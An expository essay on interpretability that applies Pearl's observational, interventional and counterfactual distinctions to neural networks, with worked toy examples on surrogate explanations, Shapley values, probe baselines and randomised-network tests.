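# Descriptive, predictive and interventional queries in interpretability

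## Observational, interventional and counterfactual distributions in a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as an image or text, into an output, such as a probability for each word that could come next. It is made of layers, each of which takes a list of numbers from the layer before it, combines them using weights fixed by training, and applies a simple nonlinear rule to produce a new list. The numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input are its activations. Interpretability is the field that tries to explain what networks do by recording or altering these activations.

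Anyone who has a network's weights can record every activation on any input, so in principle very little about the network is inaccessible. Understanding it is still difficult, partly because there are so many numbers and partly because a question in ordinary words often covers several precise ones. For example, "Does this component matter for the output?" can mean whether the component's activation varies with the output across many inputs, what would happen to the output if that activation were overwritten, or whether one particular bad answer would have been different without the component. Each of these is a query, a well-defined question about the network whose answer is a number or a probability distribution, and the three answers can all differ. The vocabulary for distinguishing them comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causation.

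### The network as a causal model

Pearl's theory starts from a structural causal model. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) uses a definition with four parts: exogenous variables U, whose values come from outside the model; endogenous variables V, whose values come from other variables in the model; a function that computes each endogenous variable from its direct causes; and a probability distribution over U. The causal graph has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect.

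A neural network fits this definition with hardly any translation. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes a small network as H1 = f1(X), H2 = f2(H1), Y = f3(H2). The input X is the exogenous variable. The hidden activations H1 and H2 and the output Y are endogenous, and the layers f1, f2 and f3 are the functions. There is no other source of chance inside this network, so once the input is fixed every activation follows. (Language models that pick their words at random add a complication, which matters mainly for questions about single cases.)

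The causal model of a neural network includes a distribution over inputs as well as the weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper on statistical standards in the field, therefore treats the pair (f, P_U) as the thing to explain, where f is the network and P_U is the input distribution. P_U represents the behaviour of interest. For example, it could be a distribution over arithmetic prompts or images from one domain. Changing P_U while keeping the same weights gives a different causal model and changes the answers to some queries.

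Researchers can observe and manipulate a neural network far more freely than the systems studied in medicine or economics. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) points out that every parameter of a language model's causal model is known, and that an experimenter can read all the variables at once and intervene as often as they like. However, the model has an enormous number of parameters with no obvious meaning, and the causal graph by itself is not much help. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) notes that interventions on single neurons reveal a causal link to every neuron downstream, which merely reproduces the network's architecture. Queries about how large an effect is, and on which inputs, are more informative.

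### One question, three answers

A network with two internal nodes is enough to separate the three kinds of query. Its input X is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. Two nodes, A and B, each copy X. The output Y is 1 if either node is 1:

A := X, B := X, Y := A or B.

The wiring comes from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, which uses the example for another purpose and leaves the probability of X=1 as an unspecified p. The value 0.3 and the calculations below are not from that paper. The formal definitions follow *A Ladder of Causal Distances* (Peyrard and West, 2020).

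The **observational distribution** is the joint distribution of activations and outputs when the network runs without intervention. We sample from it by drawing an input from P_U, running the network and recording the values. Here the values are all zeros with probability 0.7 and all ones with probability 0.3.

The **interventional distribution** comes from a changed network. The intervention do(A=0) replaces the rule A := X with A := 0. Every other rule stays the same, and inputs still come from P_U. In the causal graph, the intervention removes the arrow from X to A.

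| X | A | B | Y | Probability, undisturbed | Probability under do(A=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 |

The **counterfactual distribution** adds evidence from a run that has already taken place. Write E=e for whatever somebody observed in that run. Bayes' rule first updates the distribution over inputs:

P(U=u | E=e) = P(E=e | U=u) × P(U=u) / P(E=e).

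The intervention then goes into the network, and the updated inputs run through it. Pearl's names for these steps are abduction, action and prediction.

As an observational query, "how likely is the output to be 1 when A is 0?" means P(Y=1 | A=0), the share of undisturbed runs with A=0 in which Y=1. The table has one undisturbed row with A=0, and Y is 0 in that row, so the answer is 0.

The interventional version of the query is P(Y=1 | do(A=0)). The last column has Y=1 in only one row, which has probability 0.3, so the answer is 0.3. That row (X=1, A=0, B=1) never occurs in the undisturbed network, so no number of recordings of that network would include it.

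Suppose a run ended with Y=1, and we want the counterfactual probability that Y would still have been 1 had A been 0. Y is 1 only when X=1, so conditioning on Y=1 gives P(X=1 | Y=1) = 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1. With X at 1 and A forced to 0, B is still 1 and so is Y, so the counterfactual probability is 1.

The observational answer is low because conditioning on A=0 excludes every run in which X was 1, so B is also 0 in the runs that remain. The intervention keeps all the runs and breaks the link between A and X. A=0 then carries no information about B, which still copies an input that is 1 in 30% of cases. The counterfactual keeps only the runs in which Y was 1 and then changes A in those runs, which gives 1. If the observed output had been 0, the same procedure would have given 0. The interventional answer is the weighted average of these two counterfactual answers, 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3.

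If X were 1 with probability 0.9, the interventional answer would rise from 0.3 to 0.9, while the other two would stay at 0 and 1. The interventional answer therefore depends on the input distribution as well as the network. Asiaee says that in real experiments, every score from an intervention should come with a stated input distribution and a stated distribution over interventions.

The observational and interventional answers sometimes agree. P(Y=1 | A=1) is 1 because A=1 is a sign that X=1, and P(Y=1 | do(A=1)) is also 1 because forcing A to 1 is enough to produce the output. A researcher who checked only A=1 would see the two agree and could wrongly expect them to agree at A=0 too.

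Real language models can also have spare pathways loosely like B. *The Hydra Effect* describes experiments that knocked out attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, in a language model called Chinchilla 7B. In the paper's examples, a later attention layer then increased its own contribution and partly compensated for the missing one. B, by contrast, contributes the same amount whether or not A is working. In both cases, removing a component changes the output less than its ordinary contribution would suggest.

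The counterfactual answer of 1 depends on a convention about what "had A been 0" means. The firing squad, a standard example in the causal literature, has a similar structure. In the version in *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022), a court orders an execution, the captain signals, riflemen A and B both shoot, and the prisoner dies. On one reading, if A had not shot, B still would have, and the prisoner would still be dead. On the "backtracking" reading, A could have failed to shoot only if the court had never given the order, so B would not have shot either. In the two-node network, backtracking changes the answer from 1 to 0, because A could have been 0 only if X had been 0. Ordinary English allows both readings. Pearl's procedure keeps what the evidence established about the input and changes only A, as an experimenter does when overwriting an activation halfway through a run.

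### Pearl's ladder

Pearl and Dana Mackenzie's "ladder of causation" puts observational queries on the bottom rung, interventional queries on the middle rung and counterfactual queries on the top rung. Peyrard and West gloss the three rungs as seeing, acting and imagining. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) adds that interventional queries typically concern what an action would bring about, while counterfactual queries typically concern something that has already happened.

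In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) apply the ladder to refusal, where a language model declines a harmful request. On the bottom rung, a researcher asks whether certain activations correlate with refusal. A correlation shows that refusal can be decoded from those activations, but not that the model computes refusal there. On the middle rung, the researcher overwrites the activations and measures whether the model refuses more or less often. A change shows that the intervention works under the test conditions, but it might not work on a new kind of attack. On the top rung, the researcher takes one prompt on which the model wrongly complied and asks which change to the activations would have made it refuse.

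Each level of the ladder determines the levels below it but not those above. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) states that counterfactuals determine interventional distributions, and that the observational distribution is the result of an empty intervention. A small change to the two-node network shows why lower levels don't determine higher ones. Suppose B copies A instead of X. Undisturbed, the new network produces the same patterns with the same probabilities as the old one, so we couldn't distinguish the two from recordings. But under do(A=0), B now falls to 0 along with A, and the probability that Y is 1 is 0, compared with 0.3 in the old network.

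Peyrard and West give a higher-stakes version with two models, one in which a drug raises life expectancy and one in which it lowers it by the same amount per dose. If doses vary little and life expectancy varies a lot for other reasons, the two models generate almost indistinguishable data, yet they imply opposite policies.

A researcher with access to the full network can compute answers on any rung of the ladder, as in the two-node example. The ladder becomes a constraint when the researcher works from a limited set of recordings or from a surrogate, a simpler model that stands in for the network to explain it.

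Most of the field's basic tools fit naturally on the ladder. A probe is a small classifier or regression trained to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a sentence, from a network's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Both use activations from runs without interventions, so their results are observational, although a researcher can then alter a feature that a sparse autoencoder has found.

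The remaining tools intervene on the network. Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its activation with zero, written do(A=0), with an average or with the value from another run. Activation patching copies an activation from one run of the network into another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations to change behaviour. To propose a circuit is to claim that a particular subset of the network's components produces a given behaviour, and researchers usually test this claim by ablating everything else.

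### A model of the network is not a model of the world

The variables in these causal models are activations and the functions are layers. The models do not describe how the inputs came about. *The Hydra Effect* states explicitly that treating a network as a causal model is not a claim that networks form causal models of their training data.

Suppose a bank uses a network to score loan applicants for risk of default, and overwriting an activation that tracks whether the applicant has a guarantor lowers the score. The bank has learned how its network computes scores, but not whether having a guarantor makes anyone more likely to repay. The network may be relying only on a correlation, where people with guarantors tend to be people who would repay anyway.

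*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* (Strobel, Azeem and Leue, 2026) uses both kinds of model. Its running example is also a loan network, with five yes-or-no inputs: high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, unsecured exposure and a guarantor. A separate causal model describes how these features depend on one another in applicants' lives. For instance, high income can cause high expenses, and negative cashflow without a guarantor indicates unsecured exposure. The causal model of the network has no arrows between these features, because all five are inputs.

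The example applicant has high income, high expenses and negative cashflow, with no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives a score of 0.66, above the bank's high-risk threshold of 0.5. We can ask what the score would have been if this applicant's income had not been high. For the network alone, this means changing the income input and keeping the other four fixed. In the model of applicants' lives, the equations imply that this person's expenses would not have been high either, so two inputs change and the resulting score can differ from the one obtained by changing income alone.

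In Strobel and colleagues' case study of the US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, which provides food aid, ignoring the dependencies between inputs more than doubled the median number of causes their method reported for a prediction, and 14.9% of the reported causes were spurious according to their model of the world. The percentage depends on that model, which they assume is faithful. The network's own causal model requires no such assumption, because the weights and the choice of input distribution fix it completely.

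## How the purpose of an explanation determines the query

A network's weights and input distribution determine the answer to every query about it, but which queries are worth asking depends on what the explanation is for. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a format for recording the choice of queries.

### The interpretability task

The format treats an explanation as a surrogate that answers queries in the network's place. An interpretability task has three parts, written (μ, ℰ, D):

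- μ is a probability distribution over queries. Queries that the explanation has to answer well get high probability, and queries that don't matter get none.
- ℰ is the set of admissible surrogates, such as all linear probes on one layer or all circuits in the network.
- D measures error. It takes two answers to the same query and returns a number, which grows as the answers move apart.

Let C stand for the pair (f, P_U), the network together with its input distribution. Then q(C) is the true answer to query q, and S_e(q) is the answer from a particular surrogate e. The risk of e is its average error over the queries:

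L_μ(e) = 𝔼_{q∼μ} [ D( q(C), S_e(q) ) ]

We estimate a surrogate's risk by drawing many queries from μ, using D to measure the gap between the network's answer and the surrogate's answer to each one, and averaging the gaps. The best explanation in ℰ is the surrogate with the lowest risk. If even the lowest risk is high, no surrogate in ℰ matches the network's answers well.

For example, in the two-node network from the previous section, Y is 1 if either copy of the input X (A or B) is 1. The surrogate is the circuit {A}, which is the same network with B ablated to 0. The error D is the share of inputs on which the two outputs differ. For the query "what is the undisturbed output for each input?", the network and the circuit both give Y = X, so D = 0. For the query "what is the output under do(A=0)?", the network outputs 1 in 30% of cases, as before, while the circuit always outputs 0, so D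 = 0.3.

If μ contains only the first query, the circuit has a risk of 0 and is a perfect explanation. If μ gives each query probability 0.5, the risk is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. The network and the circuit are the same in both calculations. (They come from the paper's appendix, but this mixture of queries does not.)

Existing methods already make these three choices, usually without stating them. The paper classifies several of them, including these:

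| Method | Queries | Admissible surrogates | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Which label goes with these activations? | Linear or other small classifiers | Classification loss |
| Circuit discovery | What is the output when only the circuit is working? | Subsets of the network's components | Divergence between output distributions |
| Causal abstraction | What is the output after copying in an activation from another run? | Ways of matching a simple causal model to parts of the network | Share of wrong predictions |

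The circuit row is ambiguous. The paper's main text includes the ablation in the query, but in its worked example the query is only about the undisturbed output, and the ablation is used to build the surrogate. The researcher intervenes to construct the circuit, then checks whether it matches the network's ordinary behaviour. Passing this check answers an observational query, even though the experiment involved an intervention.

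### From purposes to queries

μ encodes most of an explanation's purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* matches descriptive understanding with queries about observational distributions, predictive goals with queries that require the surrogate to generalise to new input distributions, and control and intervention with queries about interventional or counterfactual distributions. The paper gives this mapping in a single sentence and does not develop it, and the comparison with Pearl's ladder below goes beyond the paper.

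Purpose also affects the other two parts of the task. According to the paper, people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components, so an explanation meant for human readers needs a restricted ℰ. The choice of D depends on which mistakes are serious.

Description, prediction and control look like the three rungs of Pearl's ladder, but they don't line up with them:

| Purpose | Source of the inputs | Rung of the ladder |
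|---|---|---|
| Description | The original input distribution | Observational |
| Prediction | A new input distribution | Usually observational |
| Control | Either | Interventional or counterfactual |

Description and prediction can involve the same question, "what does the network output?", and differ only in where the inputs come from. Neither requires changing the network's internals. Control covers both the interventional and counterfactual rungs, because an engineer may want to make harmful answers rarer in general or find out what would have prevented a particular one.

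The purposes can also combine. In the refusal example from Joshi and colleagues, one could ask whether an edit to the activations would still work against a new kind of attack. This query involves both an intervention and new inputs. A query's rung and the source of its inputs are therefore separate choices, and the three purposes are three common combinations of them.

Some purposes don't fit in the table. The framework in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* leaves out exploratory work, which generates hypotheses instead of testing them, and studies of what people understand from an explanation. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, describes "Role-explanations", which justify using a model in its social setting. These don't fit either, because querying a loan network's activations can't establish that a bank should use one.

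### Two ways to formalise prediction

Consider a network with two input features that outputs the first one, f(x1, x2) = x1. In the original input distribution, both features are 1 or both are −1, with equal probability. The surrogate g(x1, x2) = x2 reads the wrong feature but always matches the network's output on these inputs. On new inputs where the features are independent, the surrogate is wrong half the time, by 2 each time, so its average squared error is 0.5 × 4 = 2.

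One way to express the predictive purpose is to replace P_U with a new input distribution P'_U, so that the system becomes C' = (f, P'_U), and ask the same queries as before. This is close to the paper's wording about new input distributions. It requires a surrogate that can run on new inputs. A single stored number, such as the network's average output, may describe the old inputs well but cannot adjust to new ones.

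Alternatively, we can leave C unchanged and put queries about new inputs into μ. Each query has the form "what is the output on input x?", with x drawn from P'_U. Each query has an answer even if x never occurs under P_U, because f is defined at x. This version fits the paper's framework better because the framework assumes a fixed input distribution. It also allows mixtures of queries about old and new inputs. If 10% of the queries concern the new inputs and 90% the old ones, the surrogate's risk is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

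The two versions give the same risk if we measure error input by input, but the risks can differ if the original queries concern whole populations. Suppose μ contains only the query "what is the average output?" The network and the surrogate both average 0 on the old inputs and on the new ones, so the surrogate still has a risk of 0 after we replace P_U. Queries about individual new inputs would show that the surrogate is wrong half the time.

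### Two answers to "how much did this feature contribute?"

The same network shows how purpose can change the answer to an ordinary interpretability question. Shapley values are a popular method for dividing the credit for a model's output among its input features. They come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its players. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, write the credit for feature i as

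φ_i = (1/M!) × Σ_R [ v(S_R ∪ {i}) − v(S_R) ]

where M is the number of features, R runs over all M! orders in which the features could be revealed, and S_R is the set of features that come before i in order R. The function v(S) is the expected output when we know only the features in S. So the Shapley value is the average change in the expected output when feature i joins the known features.

There are two main ways to define v:

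- conditional: v(S) = 𝔼[ f(X) | X_S = x_S ]
- interventional: v(S) = 𝔼[ f(X) | do(X_S = x_S) ]

The conditional version averages over inputs that match the case at hand on the features in S. The interventional version sets those features to their observed values and draws the remaining features from their usual distribution, ignoring any correlation between the two groups. For the network that outputs x1, with features that are always equal and have mean zero, the values are:

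| Known features | Conditional v | Interventional v |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Feature 1 | x1 | x1 |
| Feature 2 | x1 | 0 |
| Both | x1 | x1 |

Only the third row differs. Observing feature 2 reveals the value of feature 1, because the two are always equal, but setting feature 2 gives no information about feature 1, whose mean stays at 0.

With conditional values, whichever feature comes first gets all of x1 and the other gets nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each feature x1/2. With interventional values, feature 2 adds nothing in either order, so feature 1 gets x1 and feature 2 gets 0.

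The example adapts one in which features take the values 0 and 1, from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* by Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019). They consider it an error to credit a feature that the model ignores. Their argument relies on the distinction, drawn in the previous section, between a model of the network and a model of the world. To explain the program, we imagine changing some of its inputs while leaving the others as they would have been, which is an intervention on the network alone.

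Janzing and colleagues criticize the theoretical justification for SHAP, a widely used package for computing Shapley values. The justification relied on conditional expectations, but the software approximated these with expectations that ignore correlations between features. They argue that the approximation was right and the theory was wrong, so researchers who tried to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional expectations were making it worse.

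Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between interventional and observational Shapley values depends on the application. They illustrate the use of interventional values with a bank whose rejected applicants want to know what would have to change for them to get a loan. They trained a logistic regression on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, and ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value. They then replaced up to ten features, in ranked order, with their average values and recorded the predicted log odds of default. Following the interventional ranking lowered the predicted risk far more than following the observational one.

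This result is a weak test of the interventional ranking, which was bound to do well because the model is linear. In a linear model, the interventional Shapley value is φ_i = β_i(x_i − m_i), where β_i is the feature's weight and m_i its average. This is exactly how much the log odds fall when the feature moves to its average. The result still shows that the interventional value answers the applicant's question about the model. In an applicant's real life, changing one feature can affect another, and *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a version that takes those effects into account.

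Chen and colleagues illustrate the case for conditional Shapley values with gene expression data from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. They simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 genes, chosen randomly from 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso, a linear model that tends to pick one feature from a correlated group and ignore the rest. Ranking genes by conditional value recovered more of the 40 true genes than ranking by interventional value. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would rather not discard one because the model used a correlated gene instead. Switching to an Elastic Net, which shares weight among correlated features, also helped, because it spread the credit even with interventional values.

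Conditional values can also help describe the model itself. Chen and colleagues trained a model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, without body mass index. Body mass index still received conditional credit because it correlates with features the model uses. That credit is informative to someone checking whether predictions track a sensitive characteristic that the developers deliberately left out.

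So conditional values suit description, while interventional values suit control, at least over the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) similarly recommends interventional values for debugging and finding mechanisms, and conditional values for measuring importance under the observed data distribution. However, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) describes the debate as ongoing and notes a practical disadvantage of conditional values, which is that they require conditional expectations that are difficult to estimate.

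The main objection to interventional values is that they depend on inputs that never occur. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* attributes this objection to Aas, Jullum and Løland, who worked on risk management. In the example above, setting feature 2 to 1 and drawing feature 1 independently produces the input (−1, 1) half the time, although the features are always equal in the data. We know that the network in this example outputs x1 everywhere, but a trained network might output anything on such an input, because its training never included one.

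Whether this is a defect again depends on the purpose. Behaviour on (−1, 1) is irrelevant to describing the network on its usual inputs, but it matters for predicting what the network does once the two features can differ. As a rule for new inputs, "half the credit each" becomes (x1 + x2)/2, which has an average squared error of 0.5 on independent features, while the rule that gives feature 1 all the credit makes no errors.

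### Earlier versions of the three-way division

Statisticians distinguished these purposes well before anyone applied them to the internals of neural networks. In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) separates explanatory modelling, which tests causal hypotheses, from predictive modelling, which predicts new or future observations, and descriptive modelling, which summarises data compactly. Researchers often confuse the first two. Shmueli cites a survey of 1,072 papers in two leading information-systems journals, which found 52 empirical papers with predictive claims, only seven of which did the predictive modelling or testing properly.

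Shmueli's most useful point for interpretability is about the sources of error. The expected squared error of a prediction is

noise + bias² + variance

where bias is the error from using the wrong kind of model and variance is the error from fitting it to a limited sample. Explanatory modelling concentrates on reducing bias, in order to represent the theory accurately. Predictive modelling reduces the sum of bias² and variance, so a wrong model can predict better than the correct one. For a deterministic network the noise term is zero, provided that the surrogate sees the whole input. The other two terms remain, because researchers fit surrogates to a finite number of runs. A crude surrogate could therefore predict a network better than one with the right structure and too many parameters to estimate.

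The parallel with neural networks is imperfect. The social scientists Shmueli describes mostly use observational data and rely on theory for the causal direction, whereas interpretability researchers can intervene directly. Shmueli's definition of prediction is also less demanding, because new observations may come from the same distribution as the old ones, while *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* associates prediction with a change of distribution.

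In *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018), Hernán, Hsu and Healy divide data science into description, prediction and counterfactual prediction. Their division is probably the closest precedent for the mapping. Counterfactual prediction means using data to predict what the world would be like if something about it had been different. Like control, it covers the upper two rungs of Pearl's ladder.

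*Models and meaning*, a textbook chapter on data analysis from marginaleffects, divides the goals differently, into model description, data description, causal inference and out-of-sample prediction. Its examples of model description include a lender that compares predicted default risk across ethnic groups while holding the other predictors constant. That query is about changing an input, so the mapping would put it under control. When a paper calls its results "descriptive", readers therefore still need to know which query it answered.

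In *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (2022), Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues distinguish auditing a model from using it to learn about the world, and they attribute disputes over feature importance to confusion between the two. An auditor may care how a model behaves on unrealistic combinations of features, whereas a scientist cares only about the properties of the model that reflect the phenomenon being studied. Chen and colleagues' examples of the bank and the biologist differ in roughly the same way.

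They also resist a sharp separation between prediction and explanation. In their example, a neural network predicts Portuguese students' maths grades from all the available attributes. A researcher then uses the network to describe the population, averaging its predictions over students with the same grade in Portuguese to estimate how maths grades vary with language grades.

Philosophers have also argued that explanation depends on purpose. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) for the claim that the appropriate description depends on one's purposes. It includes Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) among its sources for treating explanations as useful models.

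Yao sorts explanations by the intervention they are meant to support. If we ask why a classifier labels images as it does, we may want to know which features of an image matter or how common each label is in the dataset, and these answers identify different things we could change. On this account, every purpose is a form of control, which seems too strong. The question of whether a model's mortality predictions track body mass index has a definite answer before anybody considers changing the model.

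### Is the best explanation objective once the task is fixed?

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that there is no single correct explanation of a network, but claims that fixing (μ, ℰ, D) turns explanation into an "objective inference problem", in which the best surrogate depends on the system and the task. Two researchers who disagree about what matters could still agree on which explanation is best for a stated task.

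The network that outputs x1 supports a qualified version of this claim. Take new inputs with independent features, and let ℰ contain just two surrogates, one that outputs x2 and one that always outputs 0:

| Surrogate | Average squared error | Share of outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always x2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Always 0 | 1 | 1 |

The constant 0 is the better explanation under squared error, because it is never far off, but x2 is better if only exact answers count. Each result is objective, in that anyone can check it and nobody's preferences enter the calculation. But the researcher's choice of D determined which surrogate was better, since the queries and candidates stayed the same. Both surrogates are also poor compared with x1, which this ℰ excludes.

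The paper acknowledges that a researcher could choose a task that makes a favoured explanation rank highest. It recommends that if a researcher admits only a short list of candidates, readers should be able to see the list and treat it as an assumption. This helps, but a purpose rarely determines one exact task. For example, "Predict how the model will behave for our users" does not specify how often users will make each kind of request, and two reasonable guesses could favour different surrogates.

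A fixed task can still have several best explanations. For example, the surrogates x1, x2 and (x1 + x2)/2 all have zero error on the original inputs, where the features are always equal. Choosing one of them isn't objective, even though the set of best explanations is. The paper calls a task identifiable when it has a single best surrogate, up to differences declared harmless in advance. Even then, researchers have to estimate which surrogate is best from a limited number of queries and runs, so they may choose the wrong one.

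Realists object to making explanation depend on purpose. They hold that a network implements a particular algorithm regardless of what anyone wants to know about it, and that the job of interpretability is to find that algorithm. The example supports their view, because the network reads feature 1 and ignores feature 2 even when the person studying it is interested only in correlations.

The paper replies that its framework doesn't require rejecting realism. A realist who wants to recover the true algorithm needs evidence that singles it out, so realists must address identifiability too. Joshi and colleagues similarly treat identifiability as a question of what the evidence can recover, not what exists. Neither reply shows that there is no true algorithm, and a realist can consistently believe in one that current evidence doesn't single out.

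I think a more direct reply is that purposes matter because explanations simplify. A surrogate that answered every query correctly would serve all purposes, and a realist could reasonably call it the algorithm. The network that outputs x1 has a very short surrogate of this kind, but for a large language model the only one we can be sure of is the full set of weights, which explains very little. Anything much simpler will probably get some queries wrong, so somebody has to decide which errors are acceptable.

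Pragmatists have the opposite complaint, that this formalism is unnecessary if an explanation is useful on a concrete task. A less accurate explanation can be more useful. Yao points out that physics students start with Newtonian mechanics, which does not describe the world exactly but is easier to understand than relativity.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mostly agrees with the pragmatists, but argues that usefulness needs statistical checks. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" activity using a standard analysis. The equivalent in interpretability is a method that finds an explanation in a network with random weights. A benchmark of usefulness can mislead in the same way unless researchers check how well the method scores on such a network.

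A pragmatist who accepts those checks could still say that success on the task is enough, which is fair if the benchmark matches the eventual use, since a concrete task already amounts to a choice of μ and D. Success may not be enough when the benchmark is a proxy for something else. To monitor a model, a team may need only a probe that is accurate on the inputs it will monitor, but steering the model requires different evidence. Joshi and colleagues cite a case in which a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

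## Describing what a model does on the inputs it is given

To answer an observational query, we choose some inputs, run the network on them without interfering, record what happens and calculate a number from the records. Suppose we want to know how often a language model answers school science questions correctly. The input distribution P_U is then a source of such questions. We draw 1,000 of them, run the model on each, and write down 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If g(U) is the value we write down for input U, the query is the average 𝔼[g(U)] over all inputs from P_U. We estimate it by the average over our sample:

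(1/n) × Σ g(u_i)

With 820 correct answers out of 1000, the estimate is 0.82. Its standard error is √(0.82 × 0.18 / 1000) ≈ 0.012, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.80 to 0.84. The same steps work for the network's internals if g records an activation instead of an answer.

The interval accounts only for the uncertainty that comes from using a limited number of questions. If real users ask harder questions than our source supplies, 10,000 more questions from that source would narrow the interval without moving it towards the figure for real users' questions.

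### Benchmark scores, probes and feature descriptions

A benchmark score is the simplest result of this kind. It estimates the model's expected accuracy on questions like those in the benchmark, and it uses only the outputs. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, note that such a number has a clear meaning: if the error rate is low, the model will probably label a new observation correctly. (The new observation has to come from the same distribution.)

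To probe a layer, we also need the true label of each input. We train a linear probe on part of the data and measure its accuracy on the rest, which estimates how well that probe would do on further inputs from P_U. The best possible linear classifier would do at least as well, so a high score shows that a linear rule can read the label from this layer. Joshi and colleagues call the quantity "decodability". A low score is weaker evidence that the label is absent, because it could be there in a form that a linear rule misses.

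Sparse autoencoders can have tens of thousands of features, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers ask a language model to describe them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) used a typical procedure. They gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 passages on which a feature was most active and asked for a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second instance of GPT-4o-mini then read the description and 100 test passages, half of which activated the feature, and guessed which ones did. They scored the description by the share of correct guesses.

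The half-and-half split affects what this score means. Suppose a feature is active on 1% of ordinary passages, and guesses from its description are right 90% of the time for active and inactive passages alike. Among 10,000 ordinary passages, someone using the description would correctly pick 90 of the 100 active ones and wrongly pick 990 of the 9,900 inactive ones, so only about 8% of the chosen passages would activate the feature. The score of 0.9 is correct for a distribution in which the feature is active half the time.

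### Why an accurate probe can reveal little about the network

Suppose a network's hidden layer copies two independent inputs, H = (x1, x2), and its output is Y = x1. A linear probe can read x2 from the hidden layer with 100% accuracy. This result correctly describes the activations, but x2 has no effect on the output. It also reveals little about the hidden layer, since the same probe would work just as well on the raw input.

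Real networks pose the same problem on a larger scale, because their activations retain much of the input. *Excess Separability* (2026) summarises the literature as showing that a sufficiently expressive probe can recover any property computable from the input, so the probe's accuracy means little without a baseline. It credits Hewitt and Liang with showing that accuracy does not separate what the activations encode from what the probe itself can learn.

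Hewitt and Liang's remedy is a control task. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses a version of it on Pythia, a family of open language models. Each word gets a random label, drawn with the same frequencies as the real labels, and keeps that label wherever it appears, so "dog" might always count as a verb. The training and test texts share words, so a probe can score well on the control task just by memorising each word's label. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with 95% on the real task and 90% on the control has a selectivity of 5 points. A probe with 85% and 40% has a selectivity of 45 points and is better evidence about the activations, although it is less accurate on the real task.

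Researchers also use several other baselines, and they rule out different things:

| Baseline | What stays the same | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The trained network and its activations | The activations carry some information about the label |
| Random vectors instead of activations | The labels, and the vectors' size and variance | The same |
| A random label for each word | The trained network and its activations | The probe does more than memorise words |
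| A network with random weights | The architecture, inputs and labels | Training made the label easier to read |

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) uses probes to sort inputs to 13 language models into three classes according to the state of the evidence supplied to the model. The probes were right 69% to 91% of the time with the real labels and 33% of the time, which is chance, with shuffled labels. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) probes BERT, an older language model that represents each word in a sentence as 768 numbers, for elements of fiction such as time and space. For comparison, it trains the same classifier on random vectors of the same length and variance.

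Both baselines are easy to beat because neither contains any information about the input's label. A network that only passed on the words it received could beat them. To find out whether training contributed anything, we need to compare the trained network with an untrained one.

### The randomised-network test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* opens by showing what can go wrong. It runs 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT with random weights and checks whether sentiment correlates with the main directions of variation at each layer. Some correlations are "significant" at the 5% level, and a simple probe beats chance. According to the paper, these weak correlations would probably disappear after correcting for multiple tests, a step it deliberately leaves out. The harder cases are results that are far above chance but no better than a random network would give.

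For these cases, the paper's appendix proposes a hypothesis test. We choose a statistic T, such as a probe's accuracy, and calculate it for the trained network, which gives T_obs. Then we randomise the network B times, train a new probe on each version, and calculate T_1, …, T_B. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of randomised networks with T_b ≥ T_obs) / (B + 1)

If 7 out of 100 randomised networks match or beat the trained one, p = 8/101 ≈ 0.08. The added 1s count the trained network itself, so B randomised networks give a ranking of B + 1. If the trained network were no different from the random ones, it would be equally likely to take any rank, and would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). The smallest possible p-value is therefore about 0.048 with 20 randomised networks and 0.0099 with 100.

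A test that randomises all the weights can still let through some false positives, or "dead salmons", although the paper claims that none can remain. At the 5% level, the test passes up to 5% of the cases in which the trained network is no different from a random one.

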